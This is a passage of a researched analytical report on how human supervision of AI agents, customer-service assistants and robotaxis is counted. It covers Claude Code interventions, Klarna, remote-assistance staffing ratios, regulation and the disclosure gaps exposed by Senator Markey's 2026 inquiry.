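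Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest Claude Code tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some of the earlier interventions may have been unnecessary, but the agent may also have improved, since Anthropic released new models during those months. It seems likely that people supervise agents more than they need to, given how much supervision varies between users of the same product. The amount of excess supervision is much less certain, and agents have changed a good deal since these figures were collected.

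### Checking the code afterwards

Supervision can continue after the agent stops, because somebody may still have to read the code. That person could be a colleague who never used the agent and whose time does not appear in its records. The February study notes that it could not observe this kind of later review.

The volume of output suggests that checking could take more human time than everything else. In the second Anthropic study, the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Someone reading at 200 words a minute would need 12 minutes to read that, or 48 minutes for a four-turn session. Experts' prompts produced about 3,200 words each, which would take 16 minutes. Some of the output is probably commands and notes that nobody needs to study, but code that does need checking is usually slower to read than prose.

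People do not necessarily read everything an agent produces. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to the same study, but that figure does not show how much of the time goes to giving instructions, waiting or checking. It could also rise as the agent improves, if people find more uses for it. In Microsoft's 2026 survey of 20,000 people who use AI at work, 86% described its output as a starting point, not a final answer. Half said quality control of that output was becoming a more important skill, more than said so of any other skill. These answers suggest that people think checking matters, but they don't show how much of it people do.

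Skipping the checks would make an agent look much more autonomous. The programmer in the example above spent 20 of the 30 minutes per task reading code. Without that step, human time would fall to ten minutes per task, and the programmer could finish 36 tasks a day instead of 12. The agent would be no better than before, and any mistakes would stay in its code until somebody found them.

Such mistakes might show up in repairs. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026, which is consistent with better code. However, people also began using the agent for more writing and data analysis, so the share could have fallen even if the amount of repair work had not.

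### Klarna's customer service assistant

Customer service is easier to study than coding because the people who help the software are usually employees or contractors. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time employees. The company also said that conversations took two minutes on average instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

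The two-thirds figure is a share of chats, and the share of human work that disappeared could be much smaller. Suppose each chat used to take an employee 11 minutes, with each employee handling one chat at a time. If people still handle a third of the chats, at 11 minutes each, human time falls to an average of 3.7 minutes across all chats, a cut of 67%. But the assistant probably took the easier questions first. If the remaining chats take 20 minutes each, the average is 6.7 minutes, a cut of only 39%.

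Klarna's other numbers also suggest that the assistant's share of chats was a poor guide to how many people the company still needed. If the assistant handled two-thirds of the chats by doing the work of 700 people, the remaining third should need about 350 people. But eMarketer's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* reported that the company was still outsourcing work to a "few thousand human agents". Even if that meant only 2,000 full-time workers, the assistant would have been doing about a quarter of the total work. This is only a rough check, because some of those people may have worked part-time or answered telephone calls and emails instead of chats.

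In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna was hiring freelance customer service agents, though a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first" and said it was still not replacing most employees who left. eMarketer described the new workers as replacements for the outsourced ones, and the total number of people answering customers may not have risen, although many people took the news as an admission that Klarna's AI assistant had failed.

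Meanwhile, the assistant kept taking on more work, by Klarna's own count. On an earnings call in November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Customer Experience Dive reported this alongside the view of Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Both could be right, because the assistant may have handled more conversations every month while Klarna found it had cut human service too far.

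Klarna probably resumed hiring after its freeze because it changed its mind about how good its service should be, not because its software had got worse. The hiring was also partly meant to let customers talk to a person, which some want whatever the software can do. An outsider who judged the software by Klarna's hiring could have concluded that it improved and then declined.

The 853 figure is no better as a measure of autonomy. It is 22% higher than 700, but it would have risen just as much if customers had asked 22% more questions and the assistant had handled the same share. It also depends on how fast people work. PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes AI tools that sped up work for the cosmetics company's own advisers. Issuing a discount code used to take an adviser about ten minutes and 15 screens, and now the adviser types a request. If Klarna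 gave its employees tools that cut their time per case by 64%, the assistant's "equivalent" would fall from 853 people to 307, even if the assistant did exactly the same work.

At L'Oréal, a person may still have been involved in every one of those cases, even though the human time per case fell by nearly two-thirds. For Klarna, the most useful figures would be the share of the assistant's conversations that a person had to take over, how long those conversations then took, and how often customers came back with the same problem. Klarna's reported fall in repeat inquiries is some evidence on the last point, but independent evidence would be more convincing because Klarna was using the assistant to cut costs before selling shares to the public.

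### Which comparisons are fair?

Present data can show, at most, trends within a single product, and changes in the mix of users can distort even those. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose that half of all sessions had come from experienced users, who approve everything automatically 40% of the time, and half from newcomers, who do so 20% of the time. The average would be 30%. If the number of sessions then doubled and all the new ones came from newcomers, the average would fall to 25%, although neither the agent nor any user had changed. Following the same group of people over time is safer, as Anthropic roughly did with its own staff. Its staff are not typical users, but the fall in their interventions alongside a rise in successful work is about the best public evidence that an agent needs less help than it used to.

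Comparisons between products are much weaker. Meta requires Muse to ask before every purchase. Claude Code asks before each action unless the user turns that off, and a Klarna customer may ask for a person before the assistant has tried to help. If Muse needed ten times as many approvals as another shopping agent, the two companies' rules might explain the entire difference.

Measurements by outsiders could help if they used the same definitions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, combines Claude Code's activity records with data on finished work from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Like Anthropic, it defines a turn as the work an agent does between one human input and the next. Such records could eventually show how many human inputs went into each piece of finished code. Calculating human minutes per task would also require timing how long people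 spend on the work.

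## What moves the ratio besides autonomy?

A staffing ratio can change a lot while the software stays the same. Fleet growth raises it. Cruise's two ratios differed more than twentyfold because they counted different people. The ratio also depends on laws, wages, tools, limits on where a service runs, the use of contractors and the amount of supervision. Outsiders could correct for most of these effects if companies published a few more figures.

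### Ratios set by law

A legal minimum for support staff can hide both how much help the cars need and any improvement in their software. Suppose a government allows at most three cars per remote worker, and a company has 3,000 cars that each need one minute of help an hour. The company must keep 1,000 workers on duty, although only 50 are busy on average. If better software halves the cars' need for help, the ratio stays at three cars per worker. If the government then drops the rule, the square-root rule suggests that the company could manage with 35 workers, or 86 cars per worker. It could have managed 46 cars per worker with the old software, so the change in the law would account for much of the jump from three to 86.

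China's often-quoted ratio of three cars per remote safety officer comes from the Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). A taxi company may use remote safety officers instead of putting one in each car if the city government approves, the cars stay in designated areas and there is at least one officer for every three cars. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

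It is unclear how many robotaxis this rule has governed. It allows remote officers only for "fully autonomous" cars, the top level of China's scale, and requires an officer on board "highly autonomous" cars, the level at which robotaxi companies usually place their own. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, had found no final version of them by October 2025.

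The ratio in the guidelines was still current in January 2025, when the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025) cited it in drafting notes for a standard on remote safety officers' work. Yet Pony.ai announced its ratio of 20 on its first-quarter 2025 earnings call. Human Progress reprints the claim that China's requirement "has since loosened", but does not name a newer rule. Pony.ai may have had separate permission from the cities where it worked, or its "remote operators" may do a different job from the "remote safety officers" in the guidelines.

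City rules also make ratios harder to compare. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) described Chinese regulation as fragmented. Shenzhen's transport bureau has drafted rules that require every car in driverless tests to have a safety officer, who monitors it in real time and takes over in an emergency. The draft also limits a company's first application to ten passenger cars, which is double the previous limit according to Greg's *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing* (2025). Such a small fleet would have a low ratio anyway. The same software could therefore have a ratio of one in Shenzhen and 20 elsewhere.

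China's mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*. The requirements described in The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) mostly concern the vehicles, which must be as safe as human drivers and have an override.

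Permits can affect the ratio even where no staffing rule applies. Nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and two weeks later three ministries ordered the whole industry to improve its safety oversight, according to Caixin Global (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China was authorising robotaxis again after several months. Pony.ai's fleet meanwhile grew by about 250 cars in two months, to more than 1,700. If Pony.ai had 20 cars per operator beforehand, and all the new cars were waiting for permits, its ratio would have risen to about 23 with no extra driving.

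Drone operators face a stricter limit. Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small drones, one person may fly only one drone at a time without a waiver. Drone light show companies get waivers and fly hundreds per pilot. The waiver requires evidence that the show is safe, but the difference in drones per pilot is far larger than any difference in how well the drones fly.

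The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office, so Waymo chose its own ratio of 43 cars per assistant. If Congress set a limit of 20, Waymo would need 150 assistants on duty instead of 70, and the ratio would fall by more than half even though the cars were no less autonomous.

Companies could correct for a legal staffing minimum by publishing the share of on-duty time that workers spend helping. In the example of 3,000 cars, workers are busy 5% of the time under the three-car rule and 77% of the time without it. Multiplying each percentage by the number of workers gives the same load, an average of 50 workers helping at once.

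### Restricted service

A company can reduce its cars' need for help by keeping them away from difficult roads, bad weather and high speeds. The ratio then rises, and the cars look more autonomous than they would in ordinary use.

Expansion has the opposite effect. Suppose the 3,000 cars all work in quiet suburbs, where each needs one minute of help an hour, and the company moves 1,000 of them downtown, where each needs three. The offered load rises from 50 to 83, the company needs 102 workers instead of 65, and the ratio falls from 46 to 29. The software is as good as before, and the company may have moved the cars because the software had become good enough to handle downtown streets.

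Regulators impose some of these restrictions. TechNode (2022) reported that an early draft of China's guidelines required robotaxis to stop running in bad weather, and the 2023 version confines them to places with "good traffic conditions". Shenzhen's draft sorts roads into four grades of difficulty. Companies must start on the easiest and pass a review before moving up, and the city can move them back down. A company that moved up would probably see its ratio fall just after showing that its software was improving.

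Other restrictions last only a few hours, such as Zoox's practice of withdrawing robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy. Suppose a company with 3,000 cars and 65 workers did this in a storm that doubled each car's need for help. It could keep only about 1,520 cars on the road. Its ratio would fall from 46 cars per worker to 23 if it counted only the cars in service. If it counted the whole fleet, the ratio would stay at 46 and would not reflect each car's greater need for help.

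The best correction is to compare minutes of human support per hour of driving at both dates, on the same roads and in similar weather. A company that had expanded could report its original service area separately. It could also publish the share of ride requests it turned down, which would show whether it was protecting its ratio by refusing difficult trips.

### Work that moves to other people

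The ratio also rises when people who aren't counted take over part of the work. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, supervised by outside vendors. Waymo includes them in its count of 70, but if it had counted only its American staff, it could have reported about 86 cars per assistant instead of 43.

A company could raise its ratio of cars to remote staff by giving up on difficult cases sooner and sending a field crew, even though this would usually take more labour. The Chinese drafting notes say one incident may involve three jobs: a remote safety officer deals with the car, a field safety officer goes to the scene and a customer service worker calms the passengers. The one-to-three rule covers only the remote officer.

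Suppose a remote worker can free a stuck car in six minutes, while a field crew needs 45 minutes, including travel. If the remote worker gives up after two minutes and calls the crew, remote time falls by two-thirds but total human time rises from six minutes to 47. Tesla's low-speed remote driving could do the opposite, lowering the number of vehicles per remote worker while reducing total human work, because it can replace a visit from what Tesla's letter to Senator Markey calls "a first responder or Tesla field representative".

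Some of the work can also fall on first responders and others the company doesn't pay, who wouldn't appear in any staffing figure. A police officer who moves a stranded robotaxi is doing a field crew's job, as is a passer-by who closes a door that a passenger left open.

Besides driving, taxi drivers clean the car, help passengers and deal with breakdowns. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *Systems Engineering*, examine how automation regroups this work into different jobs. Earlier, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Transport Policy*, used a model to estimate that automation would cut a taxi service's frontline jobs by 57 to 76%. Counting only Cruise's remote assistants suggested a larger saving of 93 to 95% of drivers' labour.

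The fall in frontline jobs is a better measure of how many people a robotaxi service employs, but it is less useful for measuring autonomy because somebody has to clean a taxi however well it drives. To correct for work that has moved to other people, a company would need to publish the total human time spent getting cars out of trouble, including time spent by contractors and field crews. It could estimate the time spent by the public from the number of times police, firefighters or passers-by moved or freed a car.

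### Fewer requests, or less supervision?

A high ratio can also mean that people are missing problems. A company whose staff watch its cars can raise the ratio by telling them to wait for requests instead.

The Chinese drafting notes expect remote safety officers to monitor each car and its surroundings even when everything is normal, while Waymo's assistants only answer requests. This difference in the job explains some of the gap between a ratio of three and a ratio of 43. A company that watches its cars could publish how often its staff stepped in before the car had requested help. If they almost never did, the watching probably added little, and the company could reasonably save money by ending it. If they stepped in every day, ending the watching would raise the ratio but make the cars less safe.

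Support staff can wait for requests only if the car can recognise when it needs help, and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 failed to recognise this. Suppose two cars each meet 100 difficult situations. The cautious car requests help in 90 and handles the other ten correctly. The confident car requests help in 30, handles 50 correctly and gets 20 wrong. It uses a third as much help, so its company could report a ratio of cars to staff roughly three times as high. The confident car is more capable in one sense, because it handled 40 more situations correctly on its own, but it also made 20 mistakes that the cautious car avoided by requesting help.

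Existing reviews of remote help would miss those mistakes. May Mobility searches its records for sessions that its assistants could have handled better, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Both checks start from cases when somebody connected to the car. To find missed requests, a company would have to review a random sample of driving in which the car never asked for help and count how often it should have. Crashes and traffic violations provide a rougher check, but they leave out mistakes that caused no harm.

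### When the help is wrong

The staffing ratio also doesn't measure whether workers give good advice. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin had requested help, but the assistant gave a wrong answer.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and Waymo's typical delay for its American centres is about 150 milliseconds each way. The bus also still had its stop arms out when the car passed. A misjudgement seems more likely, although the National Transportation Safety Board's account is preliminary.

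Waymo judges its assistants on correctness as well as handling time. When one makes a mistake, it removes their certification immediately and retrains them. It could therefore publish an error rate, which would matter even if it were very low. If 70 assistants spent half their time answering 30-second questions, they would give about 100,000 answers a day. An error rate of one in 10,000 would mean ten wrong answers a day, and one in 1,000 would mean 100, with the same number of staff.

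Improving the human help may lower the ratio. If Waymo asked two assistants to check every question about a school bus, each of those questions would take twice as much human time. The extra staff would make the cars look slightly less autonomous, even though the cars would be the same and the service would be safer. Publishing an error rate beside the ratio, preferably with separate figures for safety questions, would help outsiders recognise this kind of change.

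### Cheap labour

Low wages weaken the incentive to automate. Keeping one assistant on duty around the clock for a year takes 8,760 hours, which costs about $88,000 at $10 an hour and $350,000 at $40. Suppose that for $1 million, engineers could eliminate a kind of request that keeps two assistants busy at all times. The project would pay for itself in about 17 months at $40 an hour, but it would take almost six years at $10, and the company would probably keep the assistants.

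If cheap labour leads a company not to build an improvement, its cars really are less autonomous, and the lower ratio correctly reflects that. The ratio is misleading only as evidence of what the technology could do. Cheap labour can also make the ratio misleading about the cars themselves, because a company may have them ask for confirmation they don't need, or keep more workers idle to shorten waits.

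Robotaxi companies differ in the kind of remote workers they hire. May Mobility requires experience of remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence and good English, and must pass its training. Waymo does not give their wages, and says it uses both local and international staff to provide support around the clock. The other six companies that Senator Markey questioned have all their remote staff in the United States. If Waymo pays much less per hour, it has less reason than the others to eliminate each remaining request for help.

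The extra delay from using overseas staff offsets little of any saving on wages. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas centres, compared with 150 in the United States, so a question and answer take about a fifth of a second longer. That is less than 1% of a 30-second exchange. Remote driving is much harder to move abroad, since research cited by Senator Markey's office suggests that it can become dangerous with a delay of only 300 milliseconds. A company that relies on remote driving may therefore have to hire more expensive workers, which gives it a stronger reason to improve its software.

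Working conditions can also change the count. May Mobility's assistants take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, plus half an hour for lunch, for a total of 80 minutes in an 8¼-hour day. Counting everyone on shift, instead of only those at a desk, would lower the company's ratio by 16%.

The average hourly cost of support staff would show how strong a company's incentive to automate was. The share of staff answers that changed what a car did would help distinguish necessary assistance from mere confirmation.

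### Better tools

Faster tools, in contrast to cheap labour, raise the ratio and make unchanged software look better. If a new screen cut handling time from 60 seconds to 40, the fleet of 3,000 cars would need 45 workers instead of 65. The ratio would rise from 46 to 67 cars per worker, although each car still needed help once an hour.

However, a shorter handling time sometimes reflects better software. Motional's assistants, for example, can approve a plan that the car has proposed. Suppose approving a plan takes 10 seconds and drawing a new path takes 40. If the car's plans improve, assistants will approve more of them and the average time will fall. The car still needs a person's approval, but it does more of the planning itself.

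A company could separate the two effects by replaying old requests. Waymo already trains assistants with recordings of real events. It could give the same recordings to two groups of equally experienced assistants, one using the old screens and one using the new, and any consistent difference in handling time would come from the tools. Outsiders could make a rougher estimate if the company published its request rate, handling time and share of plans approved without changes.

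### Correcting a published ratio

These corrections can erase all apparent progress. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars two years in a row but halves its workers on duty from 100 to 50. Its ratio doubles from 30 cars per worker to 60.

During the year, a new screen cut handling time from 60 seconds to 45, and the company stopped serving a difficult district that would have kept ten workers busy. The software also became more confident. A review of unassisted driving found that the cars should have sent requests that would have occupied another 15 workers, which was not a problem the year before. Ten contractors now do field work that remote staff used to make unnecessary.

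The table adds these corrections one at a time, using the square-root rule with *b* = 2 for the remote staff.

| Figure used in the correction | Workers on duty in the second year | Cars per worker |
|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 50 | 60 |
| Handling time with the old screen | 65 | 46 |
| Help needed in the abandoned district | 76 | 39 |
| Requests that the cars should have sent | 93 | 32 |
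| Contractors in the field | 103 | 29 |

Measured like for like, the ratio fell from 30 to 29. With slightly different numbers, the company might have made real progress, but readers couldn't tell from the published rise to 60 whether it had.

The calculation assumes that the company chose how many workers to have on duty. If the law set a minimum, the calculation would have to start from the minutes workers spent helping, because the company might have far more workers on duty than the cars needed.

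## Why do companies hide or shape the count, and what makes them disclose it?

Most of the figures needed to correct a staffing ratio exist only inside the companies. Developers of robotaxis and driverless trucks log the exchanges between their vehicles and remote workers, but when a US senator asked seven of them in 2026 how often these exchanges happened, none gave a number.

### Senator Markey's fourteen questions

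On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent letters containing 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Most were about the remote workers, such as where they were, whether they had driving licences and how companies made sure they were sober. Others concerned connection delays, cybersecurity and past crashes. Two questions related directly to autonomy. In one, Markey asked how often vehicles requested help and how often that help changed the vehicle's driving plan. In the other, he asked for internal policies, including the ratio of operators to vehicles.

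Markey had some reason to distrust the figures already public. A footnote in his letter cites a former Waymo operator who, according to Reuters in 2021, had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles, which is fewer than that one operator's interventions in a typical day.

Much of this gap probably comes from definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the state counted a disengagement only when the technology failed or when safety required someone to switch it off. The rule also covered only vehicles on testing permits. A company could therefore report honestly and still leave out nearly all its remote help.

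The replies arrived between 17 February and 26 March, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report on 31 March. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes Markey's accusation of "a stunning lack of transparency". The first of the report's five findings was that companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles received help. The next two were that only Waymo used overseas staff, and that only Waymo had a substantial share of remote workers without US driving licences. Markey's office also found that connection delays varied widely between companies, and it cited Waymo's school bus incident to question the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

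The companies avoided the question about frequency in different ways. Aurora answered that it "varies" and offered a private briefing. Tesla's numbered answers skip from 1(b) to 1(d), and the company said at the end that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Waymo and May Mobility cited the question by number and called the answer confidential business information. Nuro called transparency "a core principle" but wrote that publishing the details could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal proprietary information. Motional and Zoox described how their remote help works but gave no frequency.

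### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Waymo argues that the frequency of requests would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow. This concern is reasonable for detailed figures, because Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day, and publishing those figures would show rivals where its software struggles. A single national average for the year would reveal much less. Waymo has already told the senator that requests per mile have fallen "materially", which discloses the favorable trend without letting anyone check it.

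The case for secrecy is weaker for the staffing ratio. Waymo's letter lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among its confidential information, but it also gives the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet, so anyone can calculate the overall ratio. The most charitable explanation is that Markey had asked for internal policies, and Waymo wanted to protect its rules for how many assistants to schedule in each city at each hour, which could differ a lot from the average. But Waymo did not make that distinction, and it evidently expected little harm from publishing figures that reveal the average.

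Security is a good reason to keep some figures private. Someone who knew how many assistants were on duty tonight could estimate how many cars to disable at once to overwhelm them. In 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. But last year's average number of assistants on duty and the number of requests per mile would be of little use to an attacker.

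May Mobility's objection that unstandardised figures "could be misleading" is the hardest to dismiss. Cruise's two ratios support it, since both were correct yet they differed more than twentyfold. However, May Mobility gave Markey's office its connection delays, typically 100 to 140 milliseconds and 500 at worst, although no federal standard governs those either. A company can also reduce the risk of misleading readers by publishing its definition beside its number.

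The industry could agree on a definition if it wanted to. In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance, and Aurora says it led the work on the definitions. The document covers what counts as assistance, how to train assistants and how they should respond when a vehicle requests help. Adding a standard way to count these requests would be a small change.

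No company said that its figures might look bad, which is the other obvious reason to withhold them. A union responded to Cruise's figures with talk of "smoke and mirrors", even though Cruise's assistants were helping each car only 2 to 4% of the time. Because even a low figure can draw criticism, the seven companies' silence is only weak evidence that their vehicles need a lot of help.

The published figures are probably a biased sample. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February that the company had assistants overseas. Later that month, when a small number was useful to it, Waymo disclosed how few assistants it had on duty, but it kept its request rate private. If companies mostly publish when the number helps them, published ratios will tend to be better than the industry's overall.

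### Who wants few people, and who wants many?

Companies that sell automation have a reason to make their number of support staff look small, because both investors and customers prefer fewer. A robotaxi saves money by removing the driver, but paying remote workers offsets some of that saving. Businesses that buy automation, such as restaurants that want a machine to take orders, also want to reduce the labour involved.

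Local politicians and unions often want more people involved. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a proposed ordinance that would put a paid human "safety monitor" in each self-driving car. The service workers' union SEIU backed SB 1246, a bill on robotaxi staffing, according to an analysis by the California Senate (2026). Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, argued that there must be "a human being" to respond immediately when something goes wrong (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*).

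A bill in Washington, DC would go further by letting a city agency set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, reports that the November version would also limit each company to 200 vehicles. That limit alone would reduce the number of cars per operator. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, the square-root rule would give seven operators for 200 cars, or 29 cars per operator, compared with 46 in a fleet of 3,000.

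Waymo's letter to Markey appeals to both groups. The company writes that the number of its remote assistants "pales in comparison" with the number of local jobs it creates. Tesla similarly writes that its software can drive without remote assistance, and that its remote assistance roles are creating "meaningful, high-quality American jobs". Neither company contradicts itself, but Waymo gives a precise, small number for the workers relevant to autonomy and only "thousands" for the jobs that please politicians. Waymo also decides which jobs belong in each category.

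### Presto and Nate

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system called Presto Voice that took drive-through orders. In a January 2025 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that Presto had misled investors between 2021 and 2023. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders handled by its own version of the technology needed human help. Before it introduced its own version, Presto had used another company's technology in restaurants without telling investors.

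In filings in late 2023, Presto acknowledged that remote workers, some of them in the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. This figure does not show how much work people did on each order. A worker might have taken the whole order or corrected one item, and even correcting one item could have occupied them for the whole conversation if they had to listen for mistakes. Presto settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not fine it.

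Nate, a shopping app, promised to complete purchases on other companies' websites with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC brought a civil case. They alleged that he told investors the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically, when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors, mostly in the Philippines, were entering the purchases by hand. Nate raised more than $40 million, ran out of money and sold its assets in January 2023, leaving investors with almost total losses.

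An investor who had asked Nate for human minutes per purchase, and could check the answer, would have discovered the problem at once. Counting Nate's own employees might not have revealed it, because contractors were doing the work.

### When the ratio becomes a target

A company can improve its staffing ratio by changing which workers it counts, which is much easier than improving its software. Job titles already vary. Zoox calls its remote workers "TeleGuidance tacticians", and Aurora calls them specialists. Motional told the senator that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators" and instead has Remote Vehicle Assistance, whose agents do much the same job. Motional described the job clearly, so this was hardly a deception. But a rule would have to define these workers by what they do, because if it required companies to count "remote assistance operators" by title, Motional would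 have none to report.

Counting only employees would give companies a reason to outsource. All of Tesla's and Aurora's remote workers are employees, while Waymo relies partly on outside vendors. If investors compared the companies by employees alone, Tesla and Aurora would look worse because they hired their workers directly.

Even a count of everyone on duty depends on the time of day. Waymo's example shifts for its assistants run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., so each overlaps the next by an hour. If 62 people worked each shift, there would be 62 on duty for most of the day and 124 during the three changeover hours, for an average of about 70. With 3,000 cars, the company could truthfully report 48 cars per worker for most of the day, 24 during changeovers, or 43 on average.

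A legal minimum would encourage companies to inflate the count instead. A company required to have one remote operator for every three cars could train its customer service staff to answer an occasional request and call them remote operators. It would comply with the law, but the cars would get no more help than before. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer would be harder to meet without providing more help. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* makes a similar argument against the bill, objecting to "inflexible mandates with arbitrary criteria" where the state could have set performance standards.

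### What does the law make companies disclose?

US securities law punishes misleading statements, but it does not generally require companies to publish how many people support an AI system. Presto got into trouble for what it told investors, whereas a company that says nothing about its support staff is usually safe unless its silence makes its other statements misleading. This favours vague claims, such as Nuro's statement that its software is designed to handle "the vast majority of driving scenarios" independently. That would be hard to prove false whether the true figure was 90% or 99.99%.

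Robotaxi companies also need permits, which gives regulators more power to demand information. California withdrew Cruise's permit in 2023 after claims that the company had shown officials a video of its crash but paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could then only suspend or revoke a permit. Under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, it can also reduce a company's fleet, hours or service area. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) describes a new kind of notice that requires companies to provide information about risky driving and other problems. The DMV can penalise a company that does not respond.

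Under the new rules, the DMV also no longer collects disengagement reports. Companies must now routinely report miles driven, system failures and "immobilizations" for both test and deployed vehicles, as well as hard braking for test vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules also set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants.

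Immobilisation reports will still leave out most remote help. A driverless car counts as immobilised only if it stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on does not count. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut, but no more than 64 would count, because the cars drove on by themselves after the other stops.

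Under the definition, whether a company must report an incident also depends on the kind of help it uses. Tesla must report when an operator remotely drives a stuck car out of a traffic lane, but Waymo does not have to report when an assistant draws a path and an equally stuck car follows it. Reports must describe what the company tried before a person drove the car, so some failed remote help will appear in them.

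California will require more from July 2028, when SB 1246 takes effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or an official requests support, unless the phone network fails. Companies must also send the DMV quarterly data on immobilisations, crashes, fleetwide failures and field technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summaries. City and county lawyers can sue over some violations.

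GovBuddy's summary still describes a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, which probably comes from an earlier draft. The official digest of the enacted law contains no such ratio and doesn't mention publishing the number of remote assistants or how often cars request help. The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States, so a company with overseas staff will have a strong reason to call their work assistance rather than driving.

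Federal rules are further behind. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Zoox says its reports would mention any part remote staff played. But these reports don't cover the ordinary help that ends without a crash. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and would soon introduce a bill with "robust reporting requirements". He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

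Markey had already introduced another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, in January. It would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In June, congress.wiki listed no progress since he introduced it.

Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a requirement in the BUILD America 250 Act, a federal transport bill, that all remote staff for driverless trucks be in the United States. In CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, Gerardo Interiano of Aurora welcomes the bill. Aurora already meets this requirement because all its remote staff are in the country.

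The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to publish their moderator numbers, but no American rule described here requires a robotaxi company to publish its request rate or staffing ratio. The most revealing American disclosures came after something went wrong. Waymo explained the backlog of requests to a California regulator after the power cut, and federal investigators published an assistant's wrong answer after a car passed a school bus. Amazon did not describe the work of the people behind Just Walk Out until journalists had reported on them. Because these accounts describe bad days, nobody can use them to work out how much help the systems need on an ordinary day.

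### The smallest useful set of figures

An outsider could judge how much help a robotaxi fleet needs from five figures, published every quarter for the same service area.

| Figure | Why it matters | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven with no human driver in the car | Excludes parked cars | Compare vehicle logs with the mileage reported to regulators |
| Hours on duty for all support staff, including contractors and field crews | Shows how much labour the company pays for | Compare login records with payroll and vendors' invoices |
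| Hours those staff spent helping | Shows how much help the cars used | Compare session logs with recordings |
| Requests where the car waited for an answer or the answer changed what it did | Excludes precautionary requests that made no difference | Have an outsider review a random sample of sessions |
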